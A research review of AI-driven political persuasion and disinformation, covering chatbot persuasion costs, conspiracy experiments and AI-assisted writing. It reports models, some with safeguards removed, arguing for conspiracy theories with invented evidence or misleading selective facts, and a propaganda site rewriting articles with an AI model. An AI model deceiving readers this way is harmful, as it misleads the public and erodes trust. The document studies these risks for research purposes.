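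Honest campaigners could use AI accounts too, which might offset some of the effect. Schroeder and colleagues doubt this, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest campaigners can't pretend to be someone else. Costello, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that debunking may have the advantage where AI systems on both sides compete, since it had the larger effect on what people were willing to post.

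The argument is still partly a forecast. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, described swarms as a "plausible near-future escalation". Schroeder and colleagues say their claims are conditional, and expect the most harm on platforms that reward coordinated posting and do little to check who is behind an account.

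## The case that these tests overstate the risk

Conversation tests pay people to listen to an AI's arguments. Outside a study, most people follow politics only loosely, and few would spend ten minutes debating tuition fees with a chatbot that wanted to change their minds. Someone who never starts the conversation can't be persuaded by it and has nothing from it to repeat to a friend. If hardly anyone would start, even a large effect in a test could matter very little for a society.

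### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured acceptance and ignored reception. Political campaigns have to spend heavily just to get voters' attention.

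Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments. The first had 5,198 participants and concerned whether undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants discussed this with a chatbot that argued in favour, some watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and the rest watched an unrelated video. On a 1-to-5 scale, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

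The second experiment, with 5,267 participants, added two issues and used a newer model. It also replaced the teacher with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, which are closer to what voters normally see. The chatbot still did no better than the advertisements, which were slightly more persuasive on one of the two measures even though they took less of the participants' time.

### The price of attention

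Chen and colleagues then estimated what it would cost to persuade one voter by each method. They started from the first experiment's follow-up about a month later, when support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher among people who had seen the video or talked with the chatbot.

People watch an advertisement less attentively at home than in an experiment, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive if it ran on YouTube and viewers couldn't skip it. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest estimate. One per cent of the 5-percentage-point effect is 0.05 points, or one viewer persuaded in every 2,000. At about 5 cents per view, each persuaded voter costs $100.

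Researchers ran real advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.63 each, and running the AI added about 5 cents per conversation. If 5 conversations in 100 produce a lasting change, a campaign needs 20 conversations to persuade one voter, at a cost of about $74. Paying people to talk with the chatbot was cheaper than recruiting them through advertisements.

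| How the campaign gets attention | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement, no chatbot | $0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement for a chatbot, with $1 for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paying members of a survey platform to talk with a chatbot | $2.39 | $48 |

(The version since published in a journal puts the top of the chatbot range at $75, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy they would otherwise not have supported. That person may still vote as before.)

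Nearly all of the $74 goes to getting people's attention. If the AI cost nothing to run, the figure would fall by only a dollar. Getting many people's attention is also hard. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, fewer than one in 100. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them, and that having the chatbot talk to every American on the survey platform would persuade about 5,500.

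These response rates show how far a conversation test could overstate an AI's influence. Suppose a test finds an effect of 10 points. The average change across everyone who saw the advertisement, including the 99% who didn't engage, would be about 0.09 points. Even if secondhand effects doubled this, it would still be below 0.2 points.

The comparison with ordinary advertising may also be biased toward the chatbot. Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep 1% of their experimental effect in real life and that the chatbot keeps all of it. They chose 1% because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Those are fair reasons, but the claim that AI is cheaper still rests on a guess about advertisements. If the advertisement kept 14%, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The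 researchers also acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the transcripts suggested that survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

AI models have become more persuasive since then. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, three of the same researchers tested models available in August 2025. The models raised the share supporting the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement, but the researchers measured this only straight after the conversation. If a chatbot's lasting effect also grew by half, the $74 would fall to about $49. The campaign would need fewer conversations, but it would still spend nearly all of its money finding people willing to have them.

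### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Survey experiments are a poor way to study attention because, as the political scientist Alexander Coppock puts it, "we've already purchased subjects attention to our treatments". In *Notes on attention* (Coppock, 2025), he summarises experiments on political messages as showing that people who see a message move slightly towards it, by an amount that doesn't depend much on the person or the message. Researchers know much less about what gets people to look. One study he cites found that headlines built on conflict or clickbait attracted people who followed politics closely and put off those who didn't.

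The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2026) gives rough figures for the pattern seen in the Facebook vaccine posts, which differed far more in audience size than in persuasiveness. Some content reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as a typical item, but highly persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A typical message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually have more influence than a highly persuasive message that reaches a typical audience.

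Suppose a typical post moves each reader by 2 points on a 100-point scale and reaches 1,000 people, for a total change of 2,000 points. If an AI writes a version that is three times as persuasive, which would be an extraordinary result in an experiment, the total for the same audience rises to 6,000 points. An ordinary post that catches on and reaches 100,000 people produces a total change of 200,000 points. The AI's post could not match that with 1,000 readers, because it would have to move each of them by 200 points.

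If this is right, conversation tests measure the factor that varies less, and ranking AI models by persuasiveness does little to predict which will influence the most people. Policymakers who worry about mass persuasion would learn more from data on audiences.

### Resharing as a source of exposure

The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Content can reach 100,000 people because readers pass it on, which conversation tests also leave out. The greater variation in exposure therefore means that the tests' error could be large, but it doesn't show whether they overstate or understate the risk.

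Persuasiveness and exposure may not be independent either, partly because readers who agree with a post may be more willing to share it. Suppose a post starts with 1,000 readers and each reader brings in 0.8 new readers on average by sharing it. The first 1,000 bring 800 more, who bring 640, and so on until the total approaches 5,000. If better wording raises the average by one-eighth, to 0.9, the total doubles to nearly 10,000. If persuasiveness increases sharing in this way, even modest differences in it could matter a great deal. However, a larger audience doesn't guarantee a larger effect on beliefs. An experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook users' feeds found no detectable change in their beliefs.

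Passing content on can also avoid the expense of getting people to talk to a chatbot. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, suggests that creators persuade their followers in two ways. Creators who mostly avoided politics were more persuasive per video, apparently because followers trusted them more, while mostly political creators persuaded through the number of videos they posted. These analyses were exploratory, so the explanation is tentative. But someone who would never click on an invitation to debate a chatbot may watch a favourite cooking channel every evening. If its host repeats an argument that came from an AI, the argument reaches that viewer without a campaign paying for it.

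### Fears about AI and elections

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, make the broadest case that fears about AI and elections are overblown. They accept that AI makes misleading content cheaper to produce, but they doubt that a shortage of it ever limited its influence. The internet already holds plenty of misinformation that hardly anyone sees. Most of what does get seen reaches a small group who look for it because it suits their views, and they could already find as much as they wanted. Everyone else has limited time, and an AI-written post about an election has to compete with football and holiday photos. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* makes the same point about organised influence campaigns: AI lowers the cost of creating misinformation but not the cost of distributing it.

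Some of the experiments that Coppock reviews seem to contradict this. When researchers showed people a page of headlines with more items from one side, people read more from that side. He concludes that a campaign that puts out more content will get more of it seen. The two positions can be reconciled, because the researchers controlled what appeared on the page. Someone who uses AI to write a thousand posts doesn't control other people's feeds, so the extra posts help only if a platform or other users distribute them.

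Simon and Altay also doubt that exposure would achieve much. They cite a field experiment in which researchers showed 1.7 million persuadable US voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months and found minimal effects. In another, researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, and this made no detectable difference to turnout or to how people felt about the candidates. Both experiments tested advertisements rather than conversations, but an AI-written message in someone's feed is more like an advertisement.

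Simon and Altay also question whether a friend's name makes an AI's message much more persuasive. If closeness gave people great influence over each other's politics, the effect should be clearest in couples, but they find little evidence that people change their political views to match a partner's. Most couples agree because they chose each other partly for their similar views, and when partners do grow more alike, shared circumstances such as children or a mortgage may explain it. However, partners usually know each other's arguments already, and an AI can supply one that neither has heard. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether a forwarded AI message would persuade someone.

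Simon and Altay's evidence from actual elections comes mainly from 2024. In India, fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) during the UK general election. Meta reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's elections. Old methods, such as putting a real photograph in a false context, were far more common. Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones.

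This is good evidence that deepfakes did not flood the 2024 campaigns. It is weaker evidence about secondhand influence, because most of these counts include only content that somebody recognised as AI-made. Nobody would have counted a post about immigration that a voter had a chatbot draft and then published under their own name, or a pub conversation in which someone repeated a chatbot's argument. *Don't Panic (Yet)* also argues that AI can improve the quality of content but can hardly make its source seem more trustworthy. That is true when an unknown account posts an AI-made video, but not when a trusted person passes on AI text as their own.

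Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, similarly expect AI to reinforce people's existing habits more than it changes them. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain hard to produce on a large scale. However, they think AI could help groups with few resources produce content and monitor others, and that governments that control its development could build their preferred account of events into the technology.

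In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon applies the sceptical argument to the large 2025 study of conversations with AI. He doesn't dispute that the models changed participants' opinions, but he expects people outside a paid study to avoid or discount information they dislike, as they already do with politicians and newspapers they distrust. He is more worried that careless use of AI by governments and the media will erode public trust in them.

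### Changing habits

The main reply to these arguments is that people increasingly start conversations with chatbots themselves. Many more Americans use chatbots now than in 2024, when most of the elections Simon and Altay reviewed took place. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information and voters increasingly ask them about elections.

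If voters opened a chatbot without prompting, a campaign would avoid the $3.63 that Chen and colleagues spent on finding each participant and would pay only the 5 cents for running the AI. At 20 conversations per persuaded voter, the cost would fall from $74 to $1. Chen and colleagues themselves expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots and come to trust them.

An ordinary campaign couldn't take advantage of this, because it doesn't decide what a popular chatbot tells its users. The company that runs the chatbot does, and so might a government with power over that company or an intruder who gained control of the system. They would already have an audience. Nyhan and colleagues' worry about state control is therefore more serious than their general scepticism about persuasion might suggest.

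People who use chatbots also don't necessarily debate politics with them. The election questions that States United lists are mostly practical, such as how to register and where to vote. Surveys that Simon and Altay cite found that only 5% of people in six countries had used generative AI for the latest news in 2024, and a larger international survey put the figure at 7% in 2025. A chatbot has fewer chances to change someone's politics if they mostly use it for recipes and spreadsheets, although a person who asks where to vote could easily go on to ask about the candidates.

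## Do people repeat in public what an AI persuaded them of?

The last of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues offers the most direct evidence on whether people repeat in public what an AI persuaded them of, because it measured both what participants believed and what they would post. The AI changed what they would post far more when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, but its effect on their beliefs did not differ this much.

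### Changes in private belief

Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Popular choices included the Kennedy assassination and the moon landings. They rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that argued either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). Participants wrote about 120 words on average, and the AIs wrote between 820 and 2,580, depending on the experiment.

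In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Debunking lowered participants' belief in their theory by 12.1 points, about as much as bunking raised it, but 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more after debunking, compared with 7% after bunking. Bunking seems to have persuaded many people that their theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to drop theirs almost entirely. Participants also rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking AI's, which suggests that few noticed how much of its evidence was false.

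The second experiment used the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and the results were similar. In the third, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still lowered belief by 11 points, but bunking now raised it by only 4.6. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, the AI did not argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts.

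Accurate claims could still mislead people. In the first experiment, even the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points, because an AI can choose facts that suggest a false conclusion and leave out the context. If a participant repeated one of those facts to a friend, a fact-checker would find no error to correct.

### Changes in what people would post

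The fourth experiment used 1,272 participants and four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. All four had their normal safeguards, but their instructions allowed them to invent evidence. Participants wrote and rated their mock posts before and after the conversation.

Five AI models then scored how strongly each post argued for or against the theory, without being given any information about which conversation its writer had had. One of the researchers coded 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models about a post's direction 87% of the time. Someone counted as willing to post for the theory if their post leaned in its favour and they would probably share it.

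With Claude, Gemini and Grok, participants' belief in a theory rose by an average of 20 points after the AI argued for it (bunking) and fell by the same amount after the AI argued against it (debunking). After debunking, the share who would post for their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. What participants would post changed much less after bunking, except with GPT-5.2, where it shifted against the theory.

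| Model told to promote the theory | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post for the theory (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 | −20.8 |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant, but bunking may still have had an effect. On average, only about 160 people talked with each model in each direction, which makes a small effect hard to detect. The results for Claude and Grok narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.057 and 0.061), and two such similar results look more like a small real increase than chance.

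Bunking also did little to stop people from posting against the theory. The share who would do so fell significantly only with Claude, by 5.5 percentage points, though perhaps few of these undecided people would have posted against it in the first place.

When instructed to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Participants became less confident in the theory and less willing to post in support of it, much as if the researchers had assigned them to a conversation debunking it.

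People whose beliefs moved further tended to change their posts more, with a correlation of 0.41 after bunking and 0.34 after debunking. But debunking kept its advantage even among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the AI's side, some of whom left the conversation as convinced as before but less willing to say so.

### Threefold or 28-fold?

Costello and colleagues report that debunking changed posting about three times as much as bunking when they counted only conversations in which the AI argued as instructed. In the full sample, it changed posting 28 times as much. The difference between these two ratios comes from GPT-5.2.

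The posting shares roughly show why. With Claude, Grok and Gemini, bunking raised the share who would post for the theory by about 7 percentage points on average, and the 23.9-point fall after debunking is a little over three times that. Including GPT-5.2, where bunking lowered the share by 20.8 points, reduces the average rise to only 0.1 points. Dividing by a number so close to zero gives a huge ratio, over 100 with these shares, that a slight change in the data could double or halve. The published figure of 28 presumably comes from the study's main measure, which also accounts for how strongly each post argued its case.

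The threefold figure is more informative about people. It is also the better starting point for estimating secondhand influence, because someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would not keep using a model that argued against it. The 28-fold figure describes an equal mix of four particular models, and it would fall sharply if GPT-5.2 were replaced with a more compliant model.

Even a threefold difference may be an overestimate, because the experiment had no control group. The earlier finding that unrelated conversations leave beliefs unchanged doesn't show whether they affect what people post. Discussing the evidence for ten minutes may make people warier of posting about a conspiracy theory, whichever side the AI took. If this wariness lowered the share who would post in support of the theory by 5 percentage points in both groups, the true effect would be about 12 points for bunking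 and 19 for debunking, a ratio of 1.6. But general wariness can't explain why more people would post *against* their theory after debunking, so some of the asymmetry is probably real.

### Caution or embarrassment

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. Some of the research they cite supports this. In *Partisans neither expect nor receive reputational rewards for sharing falsehoods over truth*, Ghezae, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 3,038 people how sharing news headlines would affect their standing with people they knew. Participants expected more credit for sharing headlines they thought were accurate, even when the headlines favoured their own party. On Twitter, the true headlines also drew more approval than the false ones, measured by likes relative to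 retweets.

About a fifth of the participants, however, said they would probably share most of the false headlines they saw. They too expected more credit for headlines they believed, but the link between belief and expected credit was much weaker for them.

This is hard to apply to the conspiracy experiment. If people expect credit for sharing what they believe is accurate, someone who has just become more confident in a theory should be more willing to post it. Remaining doubt might hold them back, since a person whose confidence has risen from 50 to 70 still sees a 30% chance of being wrong in public. But a person whose confidence has fallen from 50 to 30 sees the same chance of being wrong in rejecting the theory, and debunking made people like this much more willing to post.

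People must therefore want more certainty before endorsing a conspiracy theory than before rejecting one. Fear of embarrassment would explain this at least as well as caution about saying something false. Someone with private doubts about the moon landings can say they were real without risking embarrassment, while someone who says NASA faked them can look foolish however sure they are.

The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nearly all the theories were both false and disreputable. An automated fact-check across the four experiments rated 91% of them false and 2% true. Costello and colleagues call the result a "truth advantage", but it could equally be an advantage for respectable claims. If so, people might freely repeat a false claim that sounds respectable, such as an invented statistic about taxes, and hesitate to repeat a true claim that sounds like a conspiracy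 theory.

How embarrassing a post is also depends on who reads it. The experiments in *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* used invented scenarios to vary the audience people imagined, which changed how willing they were to share partisan news. A post claiming the moon landings were faked may help someone make friends in a group that already believes it.

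The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show a gap between belief and action in the opposite direction. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), but the share of people who signed rose by almost 20 percentage points. The causes were respectable, so signers had little to be embarrassed about. The AI also had instructions to get people to sign, whereas the AIs in the conspiracy experiment had instructions only to make a convincing case.

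Getting people to act seems to require different methods from changing their minds. Across the eight persuasion strategies, how much participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effects on their attitudes (0.85) but not with the effects on signing (−0.16). An AI that helped people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, and one that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. No AI in the conspiracy experiment tried to get participants to post, so the small effects on posting there may understate what a determined campaigner could achieve.

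### Sharing AI-made falsehoods

People can also pass on AI content they come across in a feed. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, tested this with about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each participant saw eight short news items about Russia's war in Ukraine. Half were real and half were fake, and GPT-4o had produced the text and picture for half of the real items and half of the fake ones. Participants didn't know which were which.

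It made almost no difference whether an AI had produced the item. People were willing to share 31% of the AI-made items and 29% of the human-made ones. Whether the item was true mattered more, but less for sharing than for belief:

| | Real news | Fake news | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated mostly or completely real | 57% | 34% | 23 |
| Would share | 34% | 26% | 8 |

The gap for sharing was narrower, partly because few people wanted to share anything. If people were especially careful about sharing falsehoods, it should have been wider. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate.

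People may need a prompt to become cautious. Nobody told the European participants which items were false, while participants in the debunking conversations heard several minutes of counterarguments. An experiment with a proper control group supports this idea. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. Some then received links to sources, some a written fact-check, and some a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot.

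All three interventions made people less willing to share the false claims, but only the chatbot made them significantly better at telling true claims from false ones. A correction can apparently reduce sharing without much improving people's judgement. The effect on sharing was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and among the American participants it was too small to distinguish from chance. The links worked about as well as the chatbot, so the large effect of debunking on posts may owe less to AI's conversational skill than it seems.

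People's willingness to share AI content is also linked to their confidence in their own judgement. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans silent videos of everyday scenes and asked how likely they would be to share each one in a chat with family or friends. Participants mistook 38% of the AI-generated videos for real footage. Those who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share videos they judged real and less willing to share those they judged AI-made. These are correlations, and asking people where a video came from may have made them care about it more than they would while scrolling. Still, the results suggest that a convincing AI video is most likely to spread through people who feel sure it is genuine.

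Health rumours may be easier to pass on than conspiracy theories. Someone who warns a sister about a dangerous medicine looks caring, and she may forgive them if the warning turns out to be false. Xie (2025), in *Who Is Spreading AI-Generated Health Rumors?*, found that people were more willing to share a chatbot's rumour when they were using it to learn something than when they were using it for company. They were also more willing to share frightening rumours than hopeful ones. Altruism increased willingness to share when people were using the chatbot for company but reduced it when they were looking for information. Perhaps people who want to help are more careful when they are thinking about facts.

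### From stated intentions to real posts

All these sharing studies asked people what they would do. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), researchers asked people whether they would donate their social media data to research, then invited them to do so nine months later. The correlation between their answers and their behavior was only 0.28. Answers may predict sharing better than that, because donating personal data is a much bigger step than sharing a post and nine months is a long time.

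Costello and colleagues cite evidence that the political articles people say they would share in surveys are also the ones Twitter users share more. This supports survey comparisons between kinds of content more than it supports the size of the changes, since people could overstate their willingness to share everything to the same degree. A fall of 24 percentage points in the survey might correspond to 5 fewer people in 100 actually posting.

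The gap between belief and posting could be wider for real posts than for the experiment's mock posts, which had no readers. A real post might reach the writer's employer, although an anonymous account would remove most of that risk. The experiment also asked only about public posts. Someone who would never defend a conspiracy theory online might still mention it to their partner, so private conversations may follow belief more closely than posts do. If so, bunking would have more secondhand influence than the posting results suggest.

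Costello and colleagues screened out committed believers before the conversations began, which made the comparison between bunking and debunking fairer but may have excluded the people most likely to spread a theory. If posting works like petition signing, which rose mainly among existing supporters, most of the extra posts caused by an AI that promotes a conspiracy theory would come from people who already believe it.

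## Are readers persuaded by AI text that carries a person's name?

AI text that carries a person's name persuades readers, and does so slightly more than text the same person would have written alone. Röttger and colleagues measured an average advantage of 1.41 points, which came from the texts where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Telling readers that AI was involved would probably hurt the writer's reputation more than it would weaken the argument, and people who read a copied or reposted text may never find out.

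### How AI changes the impression a writer makes

The British writers in the main study edited only 23% of the paragraphs that ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek wrote for them. When asked whether they would use the AI's paragraph or their own to explain their political opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63% of cases. This saved them no effort, because they had already written their own. About half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better.

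Another 10,017 people then read the paragraphs, without knowing that AI had written any of them, and rated the text and its writer on 29 attributes. Röttger and colleagues looked for distortion, which they define as the difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and through the writer's own words. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably not have published the AI's.

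AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. Readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs more informative (+23.4 points) and clearer (+9.5), and thought the writers were more optimistic and less angry. They also thought the writers were more privileged. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as high when the writer had used AI.

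Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had reported about themselves. The impressions were less accurate when the writers used AI than when they didn't. This is evidence against the argument that AI shows readers the real writer by helping people say what they mean.

The distortion was largest when the model received the least information about the writer. When the model received only a number for the writer's level of agreement, the distortion averaged 10.5 points across the 20 attributes with a 0–100 scale. When it received a full paragraph to rewrite, the average was still 4.8 points. The distortion hardly differed between the three models, which suggests a shared cause. Röttger and colleagues think this cause is training on human ratings, because raters may prefer answers that sound confident and well informed.

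AI also made writers seem more alike. People whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded confident gained only 2.6. This removes a useful warning sign for readers. A neighbour who half-remembers an article about immigration would normally sound unsure, and readers could give the post less weight. With AI, the post may sound much like one by somebody who has studied the subject.

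These false impressions are changes in belief caused by AI output, so they count as secondhand influence even if no reader changes their mind about immigration. Someone who reads many such posts could come to think the public is more extreme and more certain of its views than it is.

### Trust and persuasion

To test whether the impressions affect behaviour, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game with real money. Each reader received 20p per paragraph and could give any part of it to the paragraph's writer. The writer would supposedly get three times that amount and decide how much to return, so giving more showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56p more than unassisted ones. The gap was 2.49p where AI had distorted the writer's image most and 0.58p where the distortion was smallest.

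In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers each rated their agreement with five propositions before and after reading a paragraph paired with each one. Two of the paragraphs were by unassisted writers, two were AI-assisted and one was about an unrelated subject such as lighthouses. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the position they argued for than the unassisted ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points where distortion was high, and there was no significant advantage where it was low.

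All three results compare AI-assisted text with human text, so none of them measures the total effect of reading an AI-assisted post. Suppose an unassisted paragraph moves its readers by 5 points (an invented figure). The AI-assisted version would then move them by 6.41. How much of that is due to AI depends on what the writer would otherwise have done. AI is responsible for 1.41 points if they would have posted their own paragraph, and for all 6.41 if they would have posted nothing because writing one took too much effort. The second case may be common on social media, since AI can turn a passing opinion into a finished argument in seconds.

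The 1.41-point average also comes from an unusual set of texts. Röttger and colleagues picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least, all from cases where the AI had worked from the writer's bullet points. The average for everyday AI-assisted writing could be higher or lower.

It is also unclear whether distortion causes the extra persuasion. AI changed weak writing the most, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many weak human paragraphs. The AI text may have had a larger advantage in those pairs because the human text was less persuasive to begin with. Röttger and colleagues favour the view that distortion itself is responsible, but they did not assign distortion at random, and both explanations predict the same result. On either explanation, AI mainly increases the persuasiveness of posts by people who would have written unconvincing ones.

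### From GPT-3 to a working propaganda site

An advantage of one or two points over ordinary writers is roughly what one would expect from earlier research. In December 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could match professional propagandists (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Iran or Russia. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write its own versions. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall.

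| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each subject, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure is probably too high. Goldstein and colleagues identified the best articles from the readers' own responses, so some of them will have scored well partly by luck, and a propagandist would have to guess in advance which articles would be most persuasive. The other rows are more useful. Even a model that is primitive by current standards came within 4 percentage points of the professionals, and a few minutes of human work closed most of the gap.

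A real campaign soon tried the same thing. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a website with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and published under the names of invented journalists. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a slant, which became obvious when parts of the instructions appeared in the published text. One article ended with a note that it favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively, as requested.

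The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier peak. To see whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the site began using AI. Both sets raised agreement with their claims, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the site equally credible. AI therefore gave this campaign more articles without making each one more persuasive. Most of the articles probably served to make the site look genuine so that readers would believe its invented stories. One of those stories, about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

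Later experiments have given mixed results on whether AI is more persuasive than human writers. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites an analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which found AI and human communicators equally able to change attitudes. The same article adds that AI did worse at changing what people intended to do. The average includes old models and skilled human writers, so AI could still have a small advantage over members of the public.

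### Warning the writers

Writers might edit AI text more carefully if they knew how it changed the way they came across to readers. They disliked some of the changes. On a scale where 100 meant full acceptance, they gave 81 to AI making their writing clearer and 35 to AI making their politics seem more extreme.

Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a pop-up warning, once before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Some warnings mentioned the changes writers disliked, some the changes they welcomed, and some both. None reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. Writers seem either to accept the distortion in exchange for a better paragraph or to doubt that the warning applies to the paragraph they were given.

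Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did little better. In a further study with 769 writers, AI made them seem 7.4 points more extreme. This was more than in the main study because the AI always worked from bullet points, which had produced the strongest effect there. Adding a 113-word instruction reduced the figure to 6.2, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A technique called reranking cut the distortion from 7.4 points to 3.4. The AI wrote ten versions of each paragraph. One model, trained on the readers' ratings from the main study, predicted how extreme each version would make the writer seem. A second model predicted from the bullet points how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have made them seem. The system chose the version closest to the second model's prediction, with a heavier penalty for making the writer seem too extreme than for making them seem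 too moderate.

Reranking also made the AI's text less popular with writers, who preferred it to their own in 49% of cases, down from 59%. Readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme, so choosing the less extreme version took away about a quarter of the gains in clarity and confidence that writers liked. A company that adopted reranking would be offering its customers text they wanted less. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the reranked paragraphs were less persuasive, although their earlier results give some reason to expect it.

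### Telling the readers

The other option is to tell readers with a label that AI made the text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that such labels made no difference to how persuasive political messages were. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. Some participants saw a label crediting an expert AI model, some saw one crediting a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

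The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average. Those with the AI label moved people 0.11 points more than those without a label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The results are therefore compatible with the label reducing persuasion by a point or two, but not with it halving persuasion. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. These results can't be explained by everyone having already guessed the source, since only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written the message.

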